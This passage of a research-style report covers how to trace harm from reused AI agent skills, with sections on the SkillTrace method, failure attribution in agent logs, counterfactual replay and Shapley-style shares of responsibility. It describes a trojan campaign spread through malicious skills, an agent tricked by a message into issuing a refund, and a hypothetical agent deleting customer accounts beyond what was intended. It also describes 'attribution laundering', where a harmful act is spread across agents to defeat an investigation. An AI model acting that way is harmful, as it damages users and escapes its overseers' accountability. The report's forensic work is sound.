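Copies in other repositories can last even longer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports a separate campaign in which AIR Security, a security company, found the malicious files in 487 public repositories after the original account had disappeared. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub links to their source, so an investigator could trace them easily. Another 20 belonged to real developers. The attacker had changed these with a stolen access token, so the account that made the malicious change belonged to a victim.

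One malicious skill from that campaign was still listed on skills.sh as having passed three security audits. A passed audit may help show that whoever installed the skill took reasonable care, but it doesn't rule out the skill as a cause of the harm.

### How SkillTrace recognises an edited copy

A hash identifies exact copies, and a fork record identifies copies made through GitHub's copying function. Neither helps when someone downloads a skill, rewrites it and uploads it as new. Lineage tests for models don't apply either, since a skill file has no weights. Chen and colleagues designed SkillTrace for this situation. It takes a reference skill and a suspected copy as inputs.

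1. It collects the words in each skill's descriptions, instructions and reference documents, leaving out common words and standard headings. This is the expression trace.
2. It collects the words and symbols in the scripts, commands and calls to other programs. This is the implementation trace.
3. A language model translates each skill into a graph of what the skill does. This is the operational trace.
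4. SkillTrace compares the two skills on each trace, which gives three similarity scores.
5. It divides each score by a threshold for that trace and takes the highest result. If this is at least 1, it refers the pair to a human reviewer and reports which parts matched.

The operational graph has four parts, written (B, A, P, R). B is the set of blocks. Each block is one operation, described by the kind of object it acts on, the kind of tool it needs, and its inputs and outputs. A describes when an agent should start the skill. P gives the order of the blocks, including branches and steps to take after a failure. R links the blocks to the tools and files they use or produce. The language model has to choose from a fixed vocabulary and leave out details such as file names, which a copier can easily change. The skill for deleting inactive accounts would have three blocks: list the inactive accounts,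 export the list, and delete each account.

SkillTrace uses Jaccard similarity for the first two traces. For the operational trace it compares the four parts separately and combines them:

s_O = 0.30 s_B + 0.10 s_A + 0.40 s_P + 0.20 s_R.

The order of operations therefore counts most. The starting conditions count least, because independent skills for the same job often have the same ones.

Chen and colleagues set the thresholds using pairs of real skills that different people wrote independently for the same job. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of these pairs' scores, so about 5% of the pairs score above it. The thresholds were 0.172 for expression, 0.139 for implementation and 0.406 for operation. The operation threshold is much higher because two people who solve the same problem are more likely to choose similar steps than similar words.

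Suppose someone rewrites B's skill in new words and new code, and the copy scores 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60 on the three traces. (These scores are invented.) Dividing each score by its threshold gives about 0.58, 0.36 and 1.48. SkillTrace flags the pair because the operational trace alone exceeds its threshold. The average of the three results is 0.81, so a rule based on the average would have missed the copy.

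### How well SkillTrace performs

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 820 pairs in which one skill reused the other, built from 100 public skills, and on 751 controls. Some reused skills were real copies that other people had published, and language models generated others to imitate how people adapt skills. The table gives the percentage of pairs each measure flagged.

| Relation to the reference skill | Whole package, Jaccard | Expression | Implementation | Operational | Strongest trace |
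|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with new metadata | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy converted to another form | 45 | 62 | 23 | 43 | 72 |
| Copy adapted for another registry | 48 | 69 | 16 | 63 | 86 |
| Copy fully rewritten by a language model | 32 | 31 | 24 | 73 | 78 |
| Code kept, documentation rewritten | 92 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Documentation kept, code replaced | 74 | 88 | 33 | 82 | 98 |
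| Independent skill for the same job | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New skill written from a task description | 7 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

Over the whole benchmark, SkillTrace had an AUROC of 0.938, meaning a randomly chosen reused pair scored higher than a randomly chosen control 93.8% of the time. It found 88.3% of the reused pairs, and 91.4% of the pairs it flagged were reused. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.898. A method that compared whole packages had an AUROC of 0.841 and an F1 of 0.783. The operational trace helped most when a language model had rewritten everything, which is probably now the easiest way to disguise a copy.

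But the 91.4% depends on the benchmark having more reused pairs than controls, while in a real registry independent pairs are far more common. SkillTrace wrongly flagged 10% of the independently written skills for the same job, double the rate of any single trace, because each pair has three chances to exceed a threshold. If an investigator compared B's file with 200 independently written skills for cleaning up accounts, SkillTrace would wrongly flag about 20 of them as copies.

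Taking the strongest trace is a sensible way to decide what a person should read, but it is less suitable for deciding whom to accuse. When Chen and colleagues averaged the three results instead, they found fewer copies (74.4%), but 97.3% of the pairs they flagged were reused. An investigator could use the strongest trace to search, then require agreement between traces before naming a source.

The method would also work poorly on a skill as simple as B's, because many people would choose the same three steps in the same order without copying anyone. Chen and colleagues warn that such common patterns shouldn't count as evidence of reuse unless something more distinctive also matches, such as an unusual example or a support script.

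They then audited 36,446 public skills from ClawHub and another registry, SkillHub. Of the 50 most popular skills on SkillHub, 49 had at least one likely copy flagged by both SkillTrace and the whole-package comparison, and one had 41 such copies. To search the entire collection, they first selected the 204,386 pairs that shared enough words or code to warrant a full comparison. Both methods flagged 43,581 of these pairs, SkillTrace alone flagged 3,030, and the whole-package method alone flagged 439. Building the operational graphs for all the skills cost about $360.

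The audit's global search did not use the operational trace to flag pairs because too many unrelated skills had similar procedures. It could therefore have missed many of the rewritten copies that this trace is best at finding. The share of copies the audit caught is unknown because there is no complete list of the real ones. The researchers read 100 pairs that SkillTrace had flagged and 100 that it had ranked low. The flagged pairs consistently contained visible evidence of reuse, while most of the low-ranked pairs appeared independent or unclear.

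Even a correct match doesn't show which skill came first, because word overlap is the same in both directions. An investigator needs publication dates or commit histories to decide. Two skills can also resemble each other because both authors used the same template. And if a popular skill has 41 likely copies, the copies probably resemble one another, so similarity to the original doesn't show which version another publisher started from.

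The match also has to include the part that did harm. If a publisher copied B's introduction and export script but wrote the deletion step independently, SkillTrace could correctly identify B as a source even though B had not supplied the harmful instruction. Its report lists the matching words, code and operations, so an investigator can check whether the harmful step is among them. Chen and colleagues did not test copiers who were trying to evade SkillTrace, and they present its results as material for human review rather than as proof of wrongdoing.

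### What is lost when an agent writes a skill

When an agent writes a skill from its own experience, there may be no earlier version of the file for SkillTrace to find. The agent creates the skill by heavily condensing a set of trajectories.

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that makes the stages of this process visible. Its agent operates ordinary desktop programs. After each attempt at a task, a language model reduces the trajectory to a list of facts about the steps, the result and any recurring problems. A second stage reads the facts from up to five attempts and proposes a new skill, an edit or a deletion. A third stage writes the skill, using only its name and a general statement of what it should do, plus the current file when revising an existing skill.

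The stage that writes the final text therefore never receives the original trajectory. The file alone doesn't show whether an instruction in the skill came from something the agent did, a mistake in the summary, or the writing model's own assumptions about how to do the task.

A skill file can also leave out the conditions that made a method safe. The twelve-month rule in B's skill file may have been reasonable if B's customers normally logged in every week. A trajectory could have included the login records that showed this, but the file contains only the rule. The file also omits the option of suspending the accounts, so C's agent had less reason to consider it.

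*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful behaviour in an agent's past experience can become harder to recognise once the agent condenses that experience into a skill, and that the skill can survive deletion of the original record. A company that finds a record of harmful behaviour should therefore look for skills that came from it and keep a secure copy of the record as evidence.

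One solution is to store the source material alongside the skill. *SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original trajectories and documents, links each skill to them, and records its versions, tests and uses. Proposed changes are compared with the old version and reviewed before release. Other agents can do this review without a person, so a record of approval wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone at the company had read the skill.

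The evidence for the system is still limited. It turned 99 of 125 source items into skills with these records, and the researchers followed one skill from creation to retirement. They did not test whether someone investigating a harmful action could use the links to find its cause.

### What usage records can establish

Hu and colleagues kept unusually detailed records of their own skills. For each skill, they recorded the task it came from, the task that prompted each revision, and every later task in which the agent retrieved it, along with the exact version retrieved. They took skill calls from the system's logs rather than from a language model's summary. The system deleted any call in the summary that was missing from the log and restored any logged call the summary had omitted.

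These records showed that, in the image editor GIMP, the agent used skills on tasks other than the ones that had produced them. The system also kept revising some skills after failures without ever solving the original task. A long list of revisions could make a skill look like the source of a problem that came from somewhere else.

Even the effect of having a skill library at all was hard to measure. Hu and colleagues compared an agent that built up a library with one whose library stayed empty, across four programs. Once skills became available, the first agent's average score was 5.7 to 18.6 percentage points higher than the second's. In the word processor, it led by 11.8 points. Most of that lead may have had nothing to do with skills, because the agent had already led by 9.1 points when both libraries were empty, and each comparison used only one run of each agent.

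Hu and colleagues conclude that they can use their records to trace which skill the agent retrieved and how the skill changed, but not to show that the skill caused the outcome. The agent may use several skills in one task, and the result also depends on the model, the agent's other actions and the state of the computer. For example, C's agent might have deleted the accounts even without B's file, because an employee had asked it to tidy up and it had full rights over the database.

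## Finding the agent and the step at fault in an execution log

To find out whether C's agent would have deleted the accounts without B's file, an investigator would start with the execution log, the record of what happened during the run. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step at fault from the log of a failed run. Most studies concern systems in which several agents share a job, so one agent's mistake may become visible only in another's work.

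### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers usually look for the decisive step, which they define in two ways. One definition is based on whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a step as a decisive error if the run succeeds after replacing that step's action with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and rerunning everything after it. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive step.

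*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails.

The two definitions can blame different agents for the same loss. Suppose C had divided its tidy-up among several components, which left this log:

| Step | Component | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Loaded B's skill file and planned to delete every account without a login in twelve months |
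| 2 | Query agent | Listed those accounts correctly |
| 3 | Checker | Should have compared the list with recent orders, but approved it without looking |
| 4 | Script | Deleted every account on the approved list |

Under the correction definition, the decisive step is step 1, because no records would have been lost if the planner had chosen suspension. Under the inevitability definition, it is step 3, because the run could still have ended well until the checker approved the list, and the script that ran afterward made no decisions. C should probably fix both components, but if only one can be named as the culprit, it is the planner under the first definition and the checker under the second.

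The correction formula does not require the replaced action to have been a mistake. If an earlier agent had merely forwarded the employee's request when it could have asked what "inactive" meant, the formula would select that harmless step. People who label logs therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as an error. *CausalFlow* (2026) automates the test by having a language model propose several corrections for a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. The more corrections the model proposes, the more steps will count as responsible.

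Inevitability is hard to establish because nobody can try every feasible continuation. *Failure as a Process* (2026) acknowledges that its "unrecoverable" errors are only those from which the researchers never saw an agent recover. Which step counts as decisive can also depend on details that have little to do with fault. If an agent rather than a script had carried out step 4, it might have refused, and the decisive step under the formula would then be 4 instead of 3. Under Chen and colleagues' written explanation, the checker would still be at fault, since its job was to catch the error. And if C had kept a recent backup, even step 4 would have been recoverable, though the log would be the same.

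### How well language models read logs

Measurement of this began with Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025 with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts had labelled one agent and one step in each log as at fault, using the correction definition. A language model then tried to identify them in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the decisive error, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent, from reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for the step, from going step by step.

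Models trained for the task do better. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained on deliberately broken runs beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Jin and colleagues trained a model on a language model's internal activations as it reads a log. Their model picked the labelled step more often than the strongest earlier method, by 5.65 percentage points on one part of Who&When and 9.19 on the other.

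A more complete log also helps. Who&When's logs record each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also records each agent's full input, the agents' configuration and the design of the system. They then removed parts of this record and measured how often a language model agent that could search the log still attributed the failure correctly.

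| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of 76% for steps is relative, from 17% to 30%. It is still a large improvement, and most of it depends on the inputs. In C's log, the checker's output is just an approval. The checker ignored the recent orders if its input included them; otherwise, the fault lies with whatever assembled the input. *CoLFA* (2026) similarly notes that, in handovers, the information needed to judge one agent's step may be in another agent's records. An investigator would also find the text of B's skill file in the input, but not the harmful part if it was in a script that the agent ran without reading.

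Even with the full record, the model named the wrong step in about 70% of cases. Letting it re-run the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. These figures assume that the model knows the correct answer to the failed task; without it, accuracy on the full record fell to 26.1%. Errors near the start were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems tested. The model found 8% of decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52% in the last third. This makes skills harder to trace, because an agent will often load a skill file early.

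Models do much better on the coarser question of whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. The best version of the judge in *Verifying the Verifiers* could run code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Its agreement with people was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between people.

### Whether the labels are right

All the step accuracies above measure agreement with a label, and experts often disagree about the label. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the failure-inducing steps in 289 logs. Their judgements differed in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of a sensible strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for instance, while another might accept starting with code. When the researchers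 asked a language model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different choices. They conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from insisting on a single right answer rather than from weakness in the models.

But agreeing with experts helps little if the experts are also wrong about the cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, looked for the cause by experiment. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored the agent's computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V(hₜ), the probability of success given the history h up to step t. A sharp fall in V marks the step where the run went wrong. The method used an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

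Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read the same runs and marked the first mistake. V did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps they marked, and only 7 marks were on the step with the largest fall. Shen and colleagues also tested 10 of a human annotator's marks, which were not clearly better, since V did not fall at 5 of them. The two newest models found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. If C asked such a model to find the mistake in its log, the model would very likely name one, whether or not that mistake had caused the loss.

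Shen and colleagues found that the largest fall usually came early, while the agent was still exploring, and that the agent was usually just reading something at that step. It had adopted a wrong idea then and acted on it later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that the step people label as decisive often comes after an agent first wrote the wrong belief into a plan. In 72% of the failed runs in that study, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The category "incorrect verification" covered 44 runs whose errors had begun in five different ways, from fabricated facts to defective instructions. So "the checker failed" may correctly describe step 3 but explain the loss poorly.

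Restarting also has limits. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so there was no single step to find. When Shen and colleagues repeatedly simulated their full procedure, it identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. They put more trust in the point of no return, the earliest step from which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 15%. This is a practical version of the inevitability definition, and it came a median of six steps after the largest fall. The study covers only single agents working on code, and they could not restore about a quarter of the runs because the programs printed different values each time.

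*Who&When Pro* avoids the labelling problem by creating failures with a known origin. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects one error and lets the run fail. It has produced 12,326 failures this way. This gives reliable labels for sudden failures, but presumably not for the gradual ones that Shen and colleagues found to be more common.

### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay reruns a recorded episode with something changed to see whether the harm still occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this with any step.

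1. For each step, record everything the agent decided from (the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history), the action it took and the result the tool returned. Give the outcome of the run a score between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a step and keep everything before it as recorded.
3. Change one thing. The investigator can have the same model decide again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from that step on.
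4. Let the agent make all later decisions afresh.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, with a confidence interval.

The repeats are necessary because a language model can choose differently each time it sees the same input. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove this randomness for models hosted by a provider, because the results also depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. Shah's tool therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. He found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, replayed exactly.

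Having the model decide again at one step also changes what happens later, which can make a step appear to be at fault when it wasn't. Suppose that C's planner chooses deletion in 80% of runs and its checker catches half of all bad lists. A replay from step 1 then ends in harm 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). The figure is 50% from step 2 or step 3, and 100% from step 4. Because the recorded run ended in harm, step 2 appears to have as large an effect as step 3. The query agent did nothing wrong at step 2, but replaying from there lowers the rate of harm because the checker runs again.

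Shah proposes choosing the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In this log it is step 3, as under the inevitability definition. However, the answer can depend on how many replays the investigator runs. If the checker caught only 5% of bad lists, there would be a 36% chance that 20 replays from step 3 all ended in harm. The investigator would then see no effect at step 3 and might blame the planner.

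The evidence that the procedure works is thin so far. Shah tested it on two artificial models in which he had planted the causes. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method found it. In the other, harm occurred only when two steps both went wrong. The steps' individual effects added up to more than the total effect, so he uses a separate calculation to divide the credit. He also demonstrates the method on a customer-support agent that a malicious message had tricked into issuing a refund. The method identified the step at which the agent decided on the refund rather than the later call that issued it. His demonstrations used simulated tools, and he does not cover tools with real side effects.

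Replay also assumes that the restored run starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that as well removed every difference. The final score was the same in all cases, so it is unclear how much such errors matter in practice. Still, an investigator has to validate a replay by running it with nothing changed and comparing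 it with the original run, because replays can agree with one another and all be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported results of this test for any agent replay method.

### Replaying company C's agent

In the original version of the case, C has only one agent, so naming the agent at fault is trivial. Any method that must choose a step from C's log will choose something that happened at C. If the correction definition is read literally, the method could even choose the employee's request, since a more careful request would have saved the records. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's own actions, which would rule out the employee's request, but the chosen step would still be one that happened at C.

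Replay can at least test the skill file, but C would have to start from a point before the agent loaded it. If C instead removed the file from the history after the deletions had begun, the agent would face a half-emptied database with no record of why, which could not have happened without the file. C also needs the database as it was before the loss, and C has no recent backup. C could build a simulated database from the exported list, but a replayed agent might look up information the list leaves out, such as past orders.

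C should then compare four versions of the run, many times each:

- with the original file, to see how often the agent deletes the accounts when nothing has changed;
- with no file;
- with an irrelevant file of the same length, a control that Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a placebo;
- with the original file, but with "suspend" in place of "delete".

If the agent deleted the accounts in 90% of runs with the original file and 10% of runs in each of the other conditions, the deletion instruction would clearly have caused most of the deletions. If it deleted them in 80% of runs without the file, the file would have had much less effect. A rate that high is quite possible, since even the unmodified model in Dang and colleagues' experiment usually chose destruction when it had only one neutral tool.

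But the replay would give the same result whether an employee of B had typed the instruction, B's student had inherited a tendency from A's model, or the student had happened to choose deletion that day. C's log starts after all of these events, so removing the file removes its effect but doesn't show where the instruction came from. Replaying the run with a different model would only show whether another agent at C would have followed the same instruction.

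To go further back, the investigator needs B's log of the run in which the student wrote the file. Replaying that run with the original open-weight model in place of the student would show whether the student's training mattered. If the original model chose deletion just as often, A's fine-tuning probably made little difference. If it usually chose suspension, that points to something in the student's training. Replay can't identify what in the training was responsible, because editing a message history doesn't remove a tendency stored in the weights. The investigator would again need control students for that.

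## Dividing causal responsibility among several agents

If the replays and control students show that A's fine-tuning, B's skill file, C's agent and C's missing backup each contributed to the loss, the next step is to measure how much each contributed. Computer scientists have proposed several measures, which can give very different results for the same events.

### When removing one agent changes nothing

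The simplest measure is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It gives sensible answers in the original case. If C's agent would only have suspended the accounts without B's file, the file is a but-for cause of the loss of the records. The missing backup is also a but-for cause, since a backup would have saved them.

The but-for test fails when several contributors could each have caused the harm alone. Suppose C runs two clean-up agents that both load B's file and send the command to delete the same accounts at the same moment. If either agent had not acted, the other would still have deleted the accounts. Neither agent is therefore a but-for cause, even though nothing else deleted them.

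*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses the example of three factories that each choose a lake to dump a pollutant in. For some combinations of choices, no factory is responsible in the but-for sense. The paper calls this a responsibility gap. The order of the decisions also matters, because when the factories choose in turn, some sequences make only the last factory responsible, while others still leave a gap.

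Timing matters at C too. Suppose the second clean-up agent is a standby that runs only if the first fails. The first agent deletes the records, so the standby never starts. The first agent still isn't a but-for cause, because the standby would have deleted them a little later. But most people would say that the first agent deleted the records, and a definition of causation should be consistent with that.

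### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed a definition for such cases. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a group of variables X with actual values x is a cause of an outcome φ under three conditions:

1. X had the values x, and φ happened.
2. For some other values x′ and some set W of other variables, changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w would have prevented φ. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
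3. No smaller part of X meets condition 2.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. In the standby case, W is the standby's inactivity. If we remove the first agent and keep the standby idle, as it actually was, the records survive, so the first agent is a cause. This comparison identifies the agent that deleted the records, though one can object that it is artificial, because C had set up the standby precisely so that it would not stay idle.

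When both agents delete the records at once, holding the second agent to its actual behaviour means the records are destroyed whatever the first does. The first agent alone therefore fails condition 2, as does the second, and only the pair is a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition also allowed W to take values it did not actually have. We could then suppose that the second agent had done nothing, in which case the records would have been destroyed only if the first deleted them, so each agent counts as a cause by itself. Each is also a cause under the NESS condition, which Porter and colleagues recommend, because either agent's command was enough to destroy the records, given its access rights and the missing backup.

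### From causes to shares

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern used the permissive definition to assign each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the cause decisive. A but-for cause has k = 0 and a degree of 1. Each of the two agents acting simultaneously has k = 1 and a degree of 1/2.

Suppose eleven agents vote on whether to delete the records and all vote yes. Five of the others would have to switch before any one agent's vote decided the result, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares of a whole and can't be used directly to divide a bill. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov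 Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) adapted the degree to agents that make a sequence of decisions.

The Shapley value does produce shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing what a group achieves together among its members. To apply it to harm, we need a number v(S) for every set S of agents. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording and investigating systems of several agents, define it as the fall in the probability of harm when a replay suppresses every agent in S:

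v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm | S suppressed).

The replay suppresses an agent by skipping its action, so the other agents find nothing in its place, not even an error message. They can react freely, including by doing the missing agent's work themselves. If the replay without suppression always ends in harm, v(S) is the probability that suppressing S would have averted that harm.

Now imagine removing the agents one at a time in random order, and crediting each with the fall in the probability of harm at the moment it goes. An agent's Shapley share is its average credit over all possible orders. With n agents, the share of agent i is

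sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S go before i. The shares always add up to v for all the agents together.

### The synergy residual

Sardianos and colleagues worry about what they call attribution laundering. A system built to defeat an investigation could spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not prevent the harm. Each agent's operator could then truthfully claim that the harm would have happened without that agent.

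Their version of actual causation follows Halpern's 2015 definition, using replays in place of equations. It catches an agent with a standby behind it, because the replay can hold the standby idle. However, for two agents that act at the same moment, it finds no cause if the investigator tests them singly. Sardianos and colleagues therefore add a figure for the whole group, the synergy residual:

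ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(single)) / v(all).

The measure ρ compares the harm avoided by removing the whole group with the total harm avoided by removing each agent separately. According to Sardianos and colleagues, a value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the combination produced the harm. A value of 0 or below means the opposite, as in a chain where any one member could have prevented the harm. They treat a high ρ as a finding in its own right, which a claimant could use against the defence that "it would have happened without me".

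A high ρ doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything. Companies often run duplicate agents so that a service continues if one fails, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that such a system has the same structure as laundering. They have not calibrated ρ or studied it in systems that are partly redundant and partly a chain.

### Three cases worked through

Three invented cases show what happens in such mixed systems. The arithmetic below applies the formulas directly and does not come from the HANSARD paper. It assumes that the harm always recurs if nobody intervenes.

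| Case | v of each agent alone | ρ | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three, all needed | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1/3 each |
| Two redundant agents | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 each |
| One executor, two possible suppliers | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the three-agent chain, removing any agent averts the harm, so v is 1 for each agent and for the whole group. The residual is (1 − 3)/1 = −2. When the agents are placed in a random order, the first gets all the credit. Each agent is first a third of the time, so each one's average share is 1/3.

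With two redundant agents, removing one changes nothing and removing both averts the harm, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The agent removed second gets the credit, and each agent is second half the time. ρ gives the intended warning in both cases.

In the mixed case, C's agent is the executor and could have installed the same deletion skill from B or from another publisher. Removing C's agent averts the harm, but removing only one publisher doesn't, because the agent would have used the other's file. If the three are removed one at a time, a publisher gets credit only when it is removed after the other publisher and before C's agent, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each publisher's share is therefore 1/6, and C's agent gets the remaining 2/3.

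The residual ρ is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, because the executor's v of 1 accounts for the whole difference. On Sardianos and colleagues' reading, this means there is no redundancy, even though the two publishers are completely interchangeable. Adding the missing backup as a fourth contributor, also with a v of 1, lowers ρ to −1 and makes the case look even more like a chain.

This is a serious weakness for tracing passed-on skills, because these cases usually have an executor without which nothing would have happened. If removing one contributor averts all the avoidable harm, and removing others never makes the harm more likely, ρ can't exceed 0. An investigator could instead calculate ρ for the suppliers alone. For the two publishers, that gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1, which correctly reflects their redundancy.

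A problem with the Shapley shares is that both publishers get 1/6 even if C's agent installed B's file and never opened the other one. The 2015 definition of actual causation distinguishes the two files, because removing B's file averts the harm when the replay keeps the other file unused. Sardianos and colleagues report causes separately from shares, so an investigator following their design would see the difference. Leaving the unused file out of the division would be better still. C's agent and B's file would then each get 1/2, since removing either one averts the harm.

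That choice matters more when there are many copies. With m interchangeable suppliers, the executor's share is m/(m+1) and each supplier's is 1/(m(m+1)). Chen and colleagues audited public registries and found one popular skill with 41 likely copies. If all 42 versions contained the same harmful step, and C's agent would have used any of them, the publisher of the installed version would have a share of 1/1,806, or about 0.06%. If no copies existed, the same conduct would give the publisher a share of 1/2.

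An attacker could exploit this by publishing the copies from many accounts. If the investigator learned that one person controlled all 42 and counted them as one contributor, the share would rise back to 1/2. The shares therefore depend on whether the investigator divides the harm among files, agents, accounts or people.

### Absence compared with doing the job well

Comparing what happened with what would have happened without an agent is odd when the agent's fault was a failure to act. In the version of C's tidy-up with several components, the checker approved the planner's bad list without looking. Its share of responsibility depends on whether the script needs its approval, though it is equally careless either way. If the script deletes the accounts unless the checker objects, removing the checker changes nothing, so its share is 0 and the planner's is 1. If the script waits for approval,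 removing the checker prevents the deletion, so the planner and checker get 1/2 each.

Comparing the checker with one that did its job is more useful. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, do this by calculating, for each set of agents, how likely the harm is if those agents act as they did while all the others do their best to prevent it. They then apply the Shapley formula to these probabilities. If a careful checker would certainly have caught the bad list, the planner and the checker get 1/2 each, whichever way the script works.

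In their own example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. Had it braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 with probability 0.6. The cars collide only if neither stops.

| Who keeps driving | Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 1 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both | 0.12 |

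Car 1's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. Car 1 gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because Mu and Najib hold nobody responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. An agent that faces a hard task with poor tools therefore gets a smaller share than one that could easily have avoided the harm.

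Mu and Najib prove that agents with identical contributions get equal shares and that an agent with no influence gets none. They also state that an agent's share never falls when the investigator widens the definition of an avoidable outcome, but this can't be true in general. Suppose the permanent loss of C's records required both the agent's deletion and the administrator's failure to make a backup. Each then has a share of 1/2. If the outcome is widened to "the records were deleted", which includes deletions that C could have reversed, the agent's share rises to 1 and the administrator's falls to 0. An investigator should therefore define the outcome before dividing responsibility, since a party could lower its share by arguing for a different description of the harm.

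Their method also requires knowing every agent's possible actions and the probability of each result. Engineers might know these for a car's brakes, but C doesn't know them for a language model and would have to estimate the probabilities by replay.

Another objection applies to Shapley shares in general. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that an agent may get more blame simply because it did more of the work. This is a problem because the most active agent is not necessarily the one at fault.

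### Comparing the measures with human judgement

Nobody can observe an agent's true share of responsibility for a harm, so researchers need another standard for testing these measures. *AUDITA* (2026) uses a simulated building full of robots, where every run can be repeated exactly. The researchers calculate each robot's responsibility by re-running incidents with changes, then score a method by adding up the differences between its shares and theirs. The score shows how closely a method matches their definition of responsibility, but not whether that definition is right.

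The other standard is how well a measure matches people's judgements of responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, note that redundancy is common when people act together and makes these judgements hard for counterfactual theories to explain. Early results favoured the Chockler–Halpern degree. In an experiment described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), groups of people played a triangle-counting game and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. A modified version of the degree predicted the ratings better than either the simple but-for test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

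Newer work is less encouraging. *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Saxena, Triantafyllou and Radanović, 2026) reports a large survey about a modified version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes over several rounds. The study compared people's judgements with several formal methods based on actual causation, and none consistently matched them. People's answers also depended on which agent they were judging and how much information was available when it decided. Sardianos and colleagues cite this result as a reason for having HANSARD report measurements and letting others reach the verdict.

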